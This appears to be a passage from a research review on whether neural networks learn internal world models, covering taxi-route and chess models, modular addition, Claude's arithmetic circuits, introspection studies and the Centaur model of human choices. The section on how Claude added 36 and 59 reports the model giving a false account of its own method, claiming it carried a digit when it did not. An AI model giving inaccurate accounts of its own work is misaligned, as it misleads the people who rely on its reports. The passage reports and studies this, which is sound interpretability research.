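| Training routes | No detours | 1% per turn | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.51 |

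Randomly chosen legal turns gave similar results, except that the random-walk model did better at a 75% detour rate, scoring 0.74. In the 1% column, about a third of the shortest-path model's routes failed. Its training routes average about 40 tokens, so a 1% chance of a detour at each turn puts a detour on about a third of routes. A single detour was therefore usually enough to make the model fail.

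Vafa and colleagues found the same weakness in language models of the time. GPT-4 solved all of their three-person seating puzzles when the clues fixed the whole arrangement. But it scored only 0.21 for compression, because it often judged a further clue possible after one set of clues and impossible after an equivalent set.

### Inside the random-walk model

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of the large random-walk model. For each intersection, they averaged the activations over many visits and subtracted the overall average. The result, which they call the intersection's feature, is a direction in the 1,600-dimensional space of activations. By picking the feature that best matched the activations at each step, they identified the taxi's position correctly at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of the intersections.

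The model might encode the taxi's position without using it to choose moves, so the researchers also edited the encoded position. With the taxi one move from its destination, they subtracted the feature for its real intersection and added the feature for another intersection, from which a different move leads to the destination. If the model uses the encoded position, it should now choose the move that is right from the new intersection. For 94% of the 4,202 intersections they could test, it did so in more than half of the trials. In a set of 200 trials, the model chose that move 93% of the time after the edit, 8% of the time when they used the features of random intersections instead, and never without an edit.

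The features also encode the streets. When Beckmann and colleagues put an intersection's feature directly through the model's output stage, the moves with a probability above 1% were exactly the legal ones for 99.4% of intersections. Probes could also predict from the activations where each legal move would lead, with 89.2% accuracy at intersections left out of their training.

Besides its map, the model has what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, a pattern in the activations that encodes the direction of the destination. When they removed it, more than 99% of moves were still legal, but the share of trips that reached a distant destination fell from 94% to 23%.

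### How an accurate map leads to wrong turns

The model has to fit features for more than 4,500 intersections into 1,600 dimensions, and it packs most of their variation into 244. The features therefore overlap, which researchers call superposition. Normally the feature for the taxi's true intersection outweighs the others. If it weakens, stray activity can make another intersection's feature stronger than it, and the model may choose a turn that is legal there but not where the taxi is.

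To test this explanation, Beckmann and colleagues added the feature of a wrong intersection at 400 points where the model had been working correctly. The model then chose an illegal move in 18% to 48% of cases, depending on the strength of the edit, and every one of those moves would have been legal at the wrong intersection. On routes where the model had already made illegal moves, clearing the stray activity cut the probability of an illegal move by 63% to 90%, depending on the type of failure.

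Features of intersections with the same legal moves tend to lie close together, so mistaking one intersection for another often does no harm. The model can then recover because it tracks its position partly by using the positions it encoded over the previous moves.

Most of the harmful errors came late in long trips. The pairs of points used to draw the map were typically 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in the training routes, and a model trained on random walks takes indirect routes. Taxis that had made at least 60 moves and still had at least 20 to go accounted for only 0.1% of positions on ordinary routes and 5.4% in this test. They accounted for 57% of the trips that left the streets. Forced detours also lengthen trips, since the least likely legal turn usually leads away from the destination. A single forced turn did not noticeably weaken the encoded position, but many together did.

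The compression test measured much the same thing. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes, 94 of which failed the test. In all 146, the model's activations indicated the correct intersection at the end of both routes. The failures arose later, during the continuations. The researchers then kept the routes fixed and changed only the destination. The share of pairs that passed fell from 98% when the destination was one to four moves away to 17% when it was more than 60 moves away. The encoded position was correct for both routes in 419 of 420 cases.

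The scoring rule makes the test very sensitive to rare slips. Thirty continuations of 85 moves contain 2,550 moves, and one rejected move is enough to fail the pair. If each move independently had a 99.9% chance of passing, only about 8% of pairs would pass.

### What each taxi study can still claim

Vafa and colleagues say a model has recovered a world model if it generates every legal sequence and no others. The random-walk model doesn't do this, whatever its activations contain. Beckmann and colleagues reran the hardest detour test on 10,000 trips, and the model made an illegal move on about a quarter of them. Vafa and colleagues are therefore right that the model is fragile and that its near-perfect score for legal turns hides this.

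But the first study also concluded that the models were "very far from recovering the true street map", which doesn't follow from their behaviour. A map drawn from a model's directions shows a false street for every wrong turn, whether the model lacks the real street or has mistaken its position. The control with random errors doesn't show which is the case, because the errors that Beckmann and colleagues traced are not random. They depend on which features overlap, and they cluster late in long trips.

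When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the model's signal for the correct position after every move, the share of trips without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, success on detours rose from 63% to 72%, and the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69. This is not a practical fix, because they had to supply the correct position themselves, but it shows that the rest of the system works better when the position is clear. Many failures remained, so either the edit is imperfect or a weak position signal is only part of the problem.

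Better training on the same routes also helps. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained smaller models on the random walks for six passes instead of one. They also trained one of the models to predict its own next internal state from its current state and the next token. With random detours at 75% of turns, this model produced valid routes 95% of the time, compared with 85% for ordinary training. Its reconstructed map still had a few false streets. Teoh and colleagues report compression scores of 0.71 for this model and 0.65 for ordinary training, but Beckmann and colleagues got 0.56 and 0.52 with the original test code.

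### The models trained on shortest paths

Beckmann and colleagues analyzed failures only in models trained on random walks. They ran some of the same measurements on the other two models from the first study and got very different results.

| Measurement | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections read correctly at least 90% of the time | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
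| Intersections where editing the position usually works | 14.9% | 16.9% | 94.0% |
| Street destinations read correctly | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |
| Intersections with exactly the right legal moves | 18.1% | 22.3% | 99.4% |
| Typical error when steering by the compass | 25.8° | 23.2° | 18.1° |

The shortest-path models track direction but show little sign of having an accurate map. The evidence from their internals is consistent with their failures on detours, and the second study does not overturn the first study's conclusion about them.

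It doesn't prove that they have no map, either. The probe in the first study could read the shortest-path model's position 91% of the time. In a separate experiment, Beckmann and colleagues found that a trained probe read the position better than their averaged features did (92% against 54%). But editing the position along the probe's directions changed the model's move as intended in only 20.5% of trials, compared with 35.5% for the averaged features. The information is there in some form, but neither method has shown that the model relies on it in the way the random-walk model does.

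The content of the training data probably explains the difference. A shortest path never contains a wrong turn, so next-token loss on shortest paths doesn't constrain what a model does after one. Even a model that matched this training distribution perfectly could fail at every detour. Random walks, by contrast, contain many wrong turns. The amount of data is a less likely explanation, because the model trained on noisy shortest paths was the same size as the random-walk model and processed more tokens (8.4 billion versus 4.7 billion, counting repeats).

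The training objective may matter too. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* reports that a model trained in 2026 on the shortest paths with a changed objective handled detours better when they occurred at 1% of turns.

Training data had a similar effect on models of the board game Othello. Vafa and colleagues tested two existing models, one trained on championship games and the other on artificially generated games. The championship model scored 0.00 for compression, and the other scored 0.98. When the researchers replaced 10% of moves with random legal ones, 5% of the championship model's games stayed legal, compared with 97% of the other model's.

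### Accurate orbits and a nonsensical force law

A model may also predict well by a different route from the one researchers expect. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler could predict where a planet would be because its orbit is an ellipse. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipse by a force between the planet and the sun, which depends on their masses and the distance between them:

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

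In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an $R^2$ (the share of variation explained) above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet. A model that had learned Newton's laws should have needed only a few examples, but this one predicted the forces poorly. They also used a program that searches for formulas to find the law that best described its force predictions. The program found a different law for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which does not depend on distance. For a comparison model that received the masses, velocities and positions directly, the program found the correct law.

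This is evidence that the model doesn't apply Newton's laws to new tasks. It doesn't show how the model predicts orbits. The model could use something like Kepler's ellipses, which involve no forces.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace the failure to how the original model received its data. Each coordinate was one of 7,000 separate tokens, so the model had to learn from scratch which positions were close together. It learned this only roughly. The best simple readout of a coordinate from its token's internal representation had an $R^2$ of about 0.86, and a model that can't recover distances accurately can't compute a force from them. Liu and colleagues instead gave transformers the coordinates as plain numbers and added noise to the training inputs to stop errors from building up. These models fitted ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler did. When the researchers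 gave the model only the most recent positions, it represented Newton's forces instead, because Newton's laws need only the last two positions and fitting an ellipse takes a longer history. The original result therefore holds for that model and its training, but it isn't a general limit on transformers.

In the orbit paper, Vafa and colleagues also returned to Othello. They trained models further to reconstruct the board and found that, even when a reconstructed board was wrong, it often allowed the same next moves as the real one. They suggest that models trained to predict moves may learn only enough of the board to tell which moves are legal. The taxi model only partly fits this suggestion, because its features also group intersections by their legal moves but still distinguish nearly all the individual intersections. During the training of a smaller taxi model, the grouping appeared before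 the precise positions.

### Sudoku and chess

Researchers can miss an internal map by looking for it in the wrong form. In 2023, two teams showed that a transformer trained on Othello games represents the contents of each square and uses them to predict moves. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, tried the same approach on a model that solved 97.5% of new Sudoku puzzles. Probes for the digit in each cell were right only 80% of the time, but probes for whether a digit was already present in a certain row, column or box were always right in the middle layers. The model had organised the grid by row, column and box, as Sudoku's rules do.

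To check that the model used this representation, Kniazev and Fijalkow waited until it was about to place a digit, then edited its activations to indicate that the cell's row, column and box already contained that digit. Edits in the middle layers changed the model's choice in over 99% of cases. At the layers where the effect was strongest, about three quarters of the new choices were legal placements on the real grid, so the edit had redirected the model rather than just breaking it.

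In chess, the position can be read from a model that may not rely on it. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 transformers on the written moves of chess games. On ordinary test games, the models trained on the most data made legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time. The models then faced an opponent that played legal moves chosen to make an illegal reply as likely as possible. The opponent drew illegal moves from every model, and from most models in nearly every game. One of the hardest to defeat, trained on 16 million human games, made an illegal move in a little under 40% of games. That rose to 86% when the games began with 60 random legal moves.

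Balogh and Jelasity also trained probes to read the board from each model's last layer. With the larger training sets, most of the illegal moves they provoked by attacking the probe were also illegal on the probe's version of the board, so the model broke the rules even though the correct information was present. They found that the changes to the activations that would improve the probe's answer were almost unrelated to those that would improve the predicted move. They conclude that in most of the models, the board read by the probe has no causal role in choosing moves.

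That conclusion applies only to the last layer, the only one they probed. In the large taxi model, which has 48 layers, editing the position worked best at layer 11, and the averaged features became harder to read in the later layers. A chess model might likewise use a board in its middle layers but make little use of it in the last, where it only has to produce a move. To find out, someone would have to edit the board in the earlier layers and see whether the moves change.

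## Addition: the same sums by different methods

Forced detours revealed differences between the taxi models that did not show up on ordinary routes. For some tasks, no test of the answers can reveal such differences, because two networks can answer every possible question correctly and still compute the answers differently. Researchers have studied this most closely for addition.

### The clock and the pizza

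In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add modulo 59, which means adding two numbers and giving the remainder after dividing by 59. People add hours the same way. A three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1, because 13 divided by 12 leaves a remainder of 1. The networks learned to answer all 3,481 (59 × 59) possible questions correctly.

Many of the networks place each number $a$ on a circle:

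$$E_a = (\cos wa, \; \sin wa), \qquad w = \frac{2\pi k}{p}$$

Here $p$ is 59 and $k$ is a whole number that sets how far apart neighbouring numbers are. On an ordinary clock, $p$ is 12 and $k$ is 1, so each hour takes up 30°.

Neel Nanda and colleagues had already described a "clock" method, in which the network adds the two angles. It can do this with a formula from trigonometry:

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb$$

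The network then gives each candidate answer $c$ a score, which is highest when $c$ is the correct remainder:

$$Q_{\text{clock}} = \cos w(a+b-c)$$

The clock method has to multiply numbers that come from the two inputs, and a transformer can use its attention mechanism for that. When Zhong and colleagues made the attention constant, the network found a method that needs no multiplication, which they call the pizza. It averages the two positions:

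$$\frac{E_a + E_b}{2} = \cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2}, \; \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

The midpoint gives half the angle the network needs, so the network has to double it. It can do so approximately with absolute values, since $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$. The score is then

$$Q_{\text{pizza}} = \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos w(a+b-c)$$

To add 8 and 6 on a 12-hour clock, the clock method adds their angles, 240° and 180°, to get 420°, which is the same as 60°, or 2 o'clock. The pizza method uses the midpoint of the two positions, which lies in the direction of 210°, and doubling that angle also gives 420°. The midpoint of 12 and 2, which also add up to 2 o'clock, lies at 30°, on the opposite side of the same line through the centre. Each answer has its own line, and the network has to find which line the midpoint is closest to, as if the circle were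 cut into slices.

The pizza method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. No two numbers are exactly opposite when $p$ is 59, but nearly opposite pairs still get weak scores. The networks compensate by using several circles with different values of $k$. In one pizza network, a single circle gave the right answer 32.8% of the time, and three circles together gave it 91.4% of the time.

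Zhong and colleagues used two measurements to tell the methods apart. Gradient symmetricity compares how the score for an answer responds to small changes in the positions of $a$ and $b$. A pizza network uses only the sum of the positions, so the two responses are the same and the measure is close to 1. Distance irrelevance divides the typical spread of correct-answer scores among pairs with the same difference $a-b$ by their spread over all pairs. A pizza network's score depends on the difference, so the spread within each group is small.

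| | Pizza network | Clock network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

Someone who sees only the networks' answers can't compute either measure. Distance irrelevance requires the scores behind the answers, and gradient symmetricity requires access to the network itself.

Other networks used neither method. Only about a third of the perfectly accurate one-layer networks arranged the numbers in clean circles, and the share was between 6% and 12% for networks with two to four layers.

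### One method or two?

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues later disputed that the clock and the pizza are different algorithms (*On the geometry and topology of representations*, 2025). They examined the original clock network and found that its first layer of neurons after the attention step forms the same disc of midpoints as the pizza network's. They also proved that the clock's circle can't arise in that layer if each neuron simply adds a wave that depends on $a$ to a wave that depends on $b$, and they observed that the neurons do approximately this. They concluded that the clock "does not occur naturally in practice".

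Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' own measurements are less clear-cut. They compared many networks with constant attention to many with ordinary attention, using a distance that is zero for identical distributions. The distance was only about 0.03 for where the neurons respond most strongly, but 0.77 for gradient symmetricity, which they describe in their table as a very strong difference. They think gradient symmetricity mainly reflects how equally the neurons treat the two inputs, and that attention has only a weak effect on this.

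*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) compares the networks more abstractly and finds that both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. By this theorem, several clues can together determine a number. For example, 8 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. Each circle in a network likewise narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates, and the circles together leave one. Whether two networks use the same method therefore depends on how detailed the description is. These two both combine clues from several circles, but the gradients suggest that they don't compute each clue in quite the same way.

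### How Claude added 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024, adds two-digit numbers. The researchers first trained a replacement model, in which 30 million "features" stand in for part of Claude's network. Each feature is active only on certain inputs, so researchers can often label it. They recorded how active the arithmetic features were on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They then traced which features influenced which others as the model completed "36+59=".

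They found that the model adds 36 and 59 along two paths. One estimates the size of the sum, with features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activating a feature for sums near 92. The other finds the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature that works like an entry in a memorised addition table, which then activates a feature for sums ending in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. Neither path carries a 1, and carrying is unnecessary as long as the estimate is within about 5 of the true sum. An estimate of 89 would lead to the wrong answer, 85.

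When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it got 95, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. They also traced how Claude computed the answer in this conversation and found the same features as before, so being asked in words had not made it switch to carrying. Their explanation is that Claude learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, while its method of adding developed separately during training. People usually explain sums by describing carrying, so Claude's reply matches human text well but is a false account of what the model did.

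The model also uses the last-digit path outside sums written with a plus sign. The feature for 6 and 9 was active in a list of references, where the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to the year before the journal's founding, which ends in 9, gives a year ending in 5. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, which matches the last digit of 9 + 9.

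### Are newer models' accounts more accurate?

The addition study covers one model from 2024, so it can't show whether later Claude models describe their arithmetic better. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) explains why asking those models would not answer the question. A model explains an earlier answer in a separate computation, which may or may not draw on whatever produced the answer. If the explanation leaves out a known cause, a reader can't tell from the transcript whether the model used information about that cause when it wrote the explanation.

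In *NeuroFaith*, Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026) compared models' explanations with their internal states on two-step questions, such as which country the director of the film *Persona* comes from. If a model's explanation mentioned Ingmar Bergman, they checked whether they could read "Bergman" from its activations while it answered. When the answers were right, they found the person or thing named in the explanation 48% of the time for the two-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 and 69% of the time for the 27-billion-parameter version. The larger model's explanations were more accurate by this measure, though the check only shows that the information was present in the activations.

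Training can improve such accounts. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to describe what features inside Llama 3.1 8B respond to. On features left out of the training, Llama 3.1 8B's descriptions scored 76 out of 100, up from 40 with prompting alone. On a harder test with whole activations, it scored 50, while the much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored at most 34. But the closely related Llama 3 8B scored 49, so similarity between the two 8B models' internals may explain most of the advantage over the 70B model.

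Some evidence of self-knowledge in models without such training has a simpler explanation. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that accuracy is not enough, since a model may correctly call itself a transformer only because it was trained to. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, re-examined two kinds of experiment:

- In one, models learned from examples to predict labels that researchers had derived from the models' own activations. Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers did as well or better using only the input words.
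- In the other, Claude models could sometimes detect that researchers had altered their activations. Singh and colleagues ran a version with four open-weight models and added a condition in which only the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. The models often reported tampering there too, so they may have detected something unusual rather than a change to their activations.

Singh and colleagues conclude that the evidence for introspection is insufficient, not that models lack it. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) mentions another negative result, in which models predicted their own temperature setting no better than they predicted other models'.

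The newest evidence on leading models is also discouraging. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six models, including DeepSeek V4, to guess an author's age, then revealed the answer and asked them to explain their mistakes. The models blamed the text or the set-up in only 4 of 603 sessions. However, the stereotype most influenced the judgements of the model that wrote most fluently about its own stereotyping.

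Reasoning written before an answer is different, because the model can use what it has written. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, studied models from three stages in the post-training of Olmo 3 7B, an open model, on sums of up to six digits. All three answered more accurately when given reasoning written by the final-stage model, which had been trained with rewards for correct answers. Blocking that model's attention to statements about carries changed its later predictions more than blocking its attention to random statements, so in such cases a sentence about carrying the 1 can be part of the calculation.

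### When the method matters

A tester can check every answer when the set of questions is small and closed. If a network gets all 3,481 sums modulo 59 right, it makes no difference to someone who needs those sums whether it uses the clock or the pizza algorithm. The method also matters less if a separate program checks each answer.

The method a model uses matters more on inputs that nobody has tested. The schoolbook method works for numbers of any length, while combining an estimate with the last digit works only if the estimate is precise enough. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) gave models from 2025 and earlier 100 sums at each length from 1 to 100 digits and asked for just the answer. Every model became less accurate as the numbers got longer, except for a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that usually ran a short program instead.

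Most of the errors were of two types. Models shifted one number relative to the other, or they carried incorrectly in borderline columns, where the digits added up to 9 or 10. These two types accounted for 63% of GPT-5's errors, 88% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 92% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The borderline errors seemed largely independent of each other. If a model errs on each of $n$ borderline columns with probability $p$, it gets the whole sum right with probability $(1-p)^n$. About one column in five is borderline, so a model with a 1% error rate on those columns would get 96% of 20-digit sums and 83% of 100-digit sums right, before counting any other errors.

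Someone using the schoolbook method has no more trouble with a column that adds up to 10 than with one that adds up to 17. We would expect errors at the borderline if the model estimates whether to carry, but they don't prove that it does. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) treats a digit that is one too low as a missed carry, on the assumption that the model adds the digits in each column correctly. An estimate that is slightly too low could produce the same wrong digit.

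A developer who relied on Claude's false explanation to find a fault in its addition would look for a lost carry, when the cause might be a poor estimate. But a child learning addition can use the same explanation, because carrying does give the right answer.

*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) replies that people can't report the brain's mechanisms either, and that both people and models explain their answers in terms of the subject matter. This is a fair reply to anyone who expects a model to list its activations, but it is less convincing for Claude's sum. "I carried the 1" describes a step in the calculation, and a person who has just done the sum on paper can usually report that step correctly.

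### What looking inside can miss

One weakness of probes as evidence about internal methods is that they can find information the model doesn't use. Dalton's probes could read the carries in Olmo's activations, so Dalton tested whether the model used them by trying to change them. The test sums were chosen so that a different carry should change exactly one digit of the answer. If the tens digits are 2 and 3, for example, adding a carry should change the answer's tens digit from 5 to 6. Replacing activations with those from a matching sum never produced the predicted answer in 64 attempts. A more flexible method, which learns what part of the activations to swap, succeeded 12.5% of the time in the final model and 1.6% of the time in the earliest. Dalton notes that the model may still use the carry in a form or place that these methods missed.

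Changing one digit in a model's answer is easier than changing a carry. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) describes a test that distinguishes the two. Researchers take the model's circuit for the tens digit in 347 + 231 = 578 and make it behave as it would in 347 + 482 = 829. If only the tens digit changes, the answer becomes 528, but if the carry changes too, it becomes 628. According to Dalton, no one has yet found a circuit in a language model that changes a digit correctly, updates the carry and leaves the rest of the sum unchanged.

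An intervention that works may have put the model in a state it would never reach by itself. Lindsey and colleagues often had to push features well beyond their normal activity to get an effect, which they take as a sign that they have found only part of the mechanism. Such an experiment shows what a feature can do, but it is weaker evidence of what the feature does at ordinary strength. Activations copied from another real input are more natural, though their combination with the rest of the network's activity may still be unusual.

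The replacement model could also differ from Claude. It doesn't reproduce Claude's activations exactly, so Lindsey and colleagues add "error nodes", which nobody can interpret, to make up the difference. It also copies Claude's attention patterns without explaining them. In one example about opposites, an important step seems to work by changing where the model attends, so their diagrams can't show it. The researchers therefore treat the diagrams as hypotheses and test them by changing features in Claude itself. They say the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

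A mechanism found in one case may be absent in others. The feature for 6 and 9 turned up in many kinds of text, but only about half of the poems the researchers checked showed signs that Claude had planned its rhymes. Networks trained on the same task can also use different mechanisms, as Zhong and colleagues found when they changed the width or attention of the modular addition networks.

### Three tiers of understanding

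Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, use findings like these to replace the question of whether models understand with a more detailed one. They start from the idea, common in philosophy, that understanding something means grasping how its parts connect. They distinguish three tiers:

1. Conceptual understanding, where a model links different appearances of one thing. Claude 3 Sonnet has a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that responds to descriptions in many languages and to pictures.
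2. State-of-the-world understanding, where a model connects such features into facts, such as that Michael Jordan plays basketball, and keeps track of changes. By this standard, the random-walk taxi model has some understanding of where the taxi is.
3. Principled understanding, where a compact circuit replaces many separate facts. Some networks memorise their training examples for a long time and then abruptly start to answer new ones correctly, usually becoming simpler inside as they do. A network that adds on circles no longer needs a table of 3,481 sums.

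Beckmann and Queloz stress that principled mechanisms exist alongside cruder ones. Claude, for example, adds by combining memorised one-digit sums with a rough estimate, and this method still works in contexts as different as arithmetic and journal references. A model may therefore have a principled understanding of one task and rely on shortcuts in another.

They discuss the objection that a feature can track the bridge without being about the bridge. Any program that compresses text well will have internal variables that correlate with the things the text describes. They reply that a real representation must also help cause the model's behaviour, in a way that explains its success. As evidence, they cite an experiment in which Claude described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge after researchers fixed the bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum.

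That experiment shows that the feature affects the output, but only at a strength that never occurs in normal use, and the result was a mistake. Lindsey and colleagues give a better example. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answers "Austin" when completing a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they replaced its features for Texas with those for California, it answered "Sacramento". In this task, the features for the state do what one would expect a representation of the state to do. A philosopher who thinks that concepts require some contact with the world outside text could accept this result and still deny that Claude has a concept of Texas.

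## Centaur: predicting what people choose

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) trained a language model called Centaur on what people did in psychology experiments, whereas language models usually learn about human behaviour from what people write. Centaur predicts which option a participant will choose next, and it did so better than established theories in nearly every experiment they tried. Psychologists disagree about whether they can learn anything from this about how people think.

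### Experiments as text

Binz and colleagues transcribed 160 published experiments by hand to create Psych-101, a dataset of 10,681,650 choices made by 60,092 participants. Each transcript contains one participant's whole session, starting with the instructions and followed by every trial in order. In one experiment, participants learn which trees grow best in each of two gardens. A typical entry records that a tree has leafiness level 4 and branchiness level 1, that the participant pressed J to reject it, and that accepting it would have earned 50 points.

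Binz and colleagues built Centaur from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. They left its parameters unchanged and trained small add-ons, with 0.15% as many parameters, on the transcripts. The loss counted only the tokens for participants' responses, so Centaur learned to predict choices rather than write instructions. Training took about five days on one graphics processor.

They trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the other 10%. For each choice, the model received the transcript up to that point and gave each option a probability. Its score is the next-token loss, counted only over the choices people actually made. They compared it with the original Llama and with 14 cognitive and statistical models, each designed for particular kinds of task. One of them, the Rescorla-Wagner model, assumes that people keep an estimate $V$ of each option's value and adjust it after every reward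 $r$:

$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha\,(r - V)$$

If someone values a slot machine at 0.5, has a learning rate $\alpha$ of 0.5 and wins 1, their estimate of its value rises to 0.75, and they become more likely to choose that machine again.

The test with new participants used the same experiments as the training. Three further tests used changed or unfamiliar experiments. These are the losses in nats, where lower is better.

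| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| New cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Third slot machine added | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | None |

A loss of 0.44 means that Centaur typically gave the participant's choice a probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for the cognitive models. Over 100 choices, this small difference makes the participant's actual sequence about 160,000 times more probable under Centaur than under the cognitive models. Centaur predicted choices better than the cognitive models in all but one experiment.

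In the cover-story test, magic carpets replaced the spaceships of an experiment in Psych-101. The next test added a third option to a task with two slot machines. The cognitive model's loss there was 0.98, not much better than the 1.10 expected from guessing at random among three options. The reasoning test used problems based on a law school admission exam, and Binz and colleagues had kept all studies of logical reasoning out of the training data. They also report good results on six other new types of experiment, including moral decisions and economic games.

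The comparison favours Centaur in one respect. Binz and colleagues gave each cognitive model a single set of parameters for all participants. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers usually fit such models to some of each person's choices and test them on the rest.

### The case for a unified model

Most psychological theories cover one kind of task. Prospect theory, for example, describes how people make choices but not how they learn, plan or explore. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Allen Newell called for unified theories of cognition, and Binz and colleagues argue that the first step is a model that can predict behaviour in any domain. They base their case for Centaur on its breadth. A theory may fit one experiment because its designers adjusted it to that experiment, but Centaur used one set of parameters to predict behaviour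 across memory, learning and decision-making, and did so better than a range of specialised models. It also predicted better than they did when the story or structure of a task changed.

The published paper describes translating Centaur into a theory of the mind as the next step, and doesn't say that Centaur is itself one. Marcel Binz made a broader claim about Centaur's predictions in the NOMIS Foundation's *AI that thinks like us*, calling it a tool to "predict human behavior in any situation described in natural language".

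### Choices without instructions

Centaur could do well without using most of the information in an experiment, because people's choices depend on their earlier ones. Suppose a participant repeats the previous choice 80% of the time. A program that always gives the previous choice a probability of 80% uses no information about the task, yet its loss is 0.50 nats, compared with 0.69 for a coin toss. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu conclude that much of Centaur's advantage comes from such dependencies.

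Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition*, tested this on the four tasks where Centaur fitted people best. They altered the transcripts in three ways:

- They removed the instructions but kept the trials. Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks.
- They replaced the instructions with an order always to output J. Centaur again beat the cognitive models on all four tasks, by continuing to predict what the participants did.
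- They removed everything except the choices. Centaur beat the cognitive models on two of the four tasks.

Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues. The third result is the best evidence for this, since a list of key presses contains no information about trees or gardens. The second is harder to interpret because the participants in the transcripts never saw the false instruction and often pressed other keys, so a good predictor should predict that they would keep doing so. Centaur also did significantly better with the original transcripts than with any of the altered ones, so it uses some of the information that Liu and Ding removed.

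Oh and Gobet (2026) ran a more detailed version of this test in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*. They trained 14 smaller models on Psych-101 and removed different parts of the transcripts from 27 experiments. In one condition, they kept the choices and the layout of each trial but substituted placeholders for the details of what participants saw and what happened. By the paper's measure, this removed 75.7% of the information the models had learned, and it pushed their predictions below chance. Choice history alone therefore does not explain how well these models normally predict.

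However, the figure may overstate how much the models rely on the details. A model that had only lost information could still score at chance by guessing. Scores below chance suggest that the unfamiliar placeholders also skewed the models' predictions.

Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking* reports that Binz and colleagues had not responded to questions about Liu and Ding's study by the time of publication. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, a later paper by Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), bears on the objection. It introduced Psych-201, a dataset of about 26 million responses from 208,021 participants. On Psych-201 tasks that Centaur had not trained on, it predicted people better than the original Llama did, by 0.28 standard deviations (standard error 0.10). This is evidence against Centaur having merely memorised its training experiments, but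 it doesn't rule out a shortcut that works in many experiments, such as expecting people to repeat themselves.

### Predicting a choice and producing a session

In the main tests, Centaur always had the participant's real previous choices as input. To try out an experiment before recruiting anyone, a researcher needs the model to produce a whole session, in which each prediction becomes part of the transcript for the next.

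Namazova and colleagues use two slot machines to show how a model can predict choices well without reproducing the behavior being studied. The first machine pays out 80% of the time and the second 20%, until the odds swap after 50 turns. If a person notices the swap and changes machines once, after turn 55, a rule that always predicts the previous choice gets 98 of the last 99 choices right and misses only the switch. But when the same rule is used to generate choices, it stays with one machine for all 100 turns, so it never makes the switch that the experiment measures.

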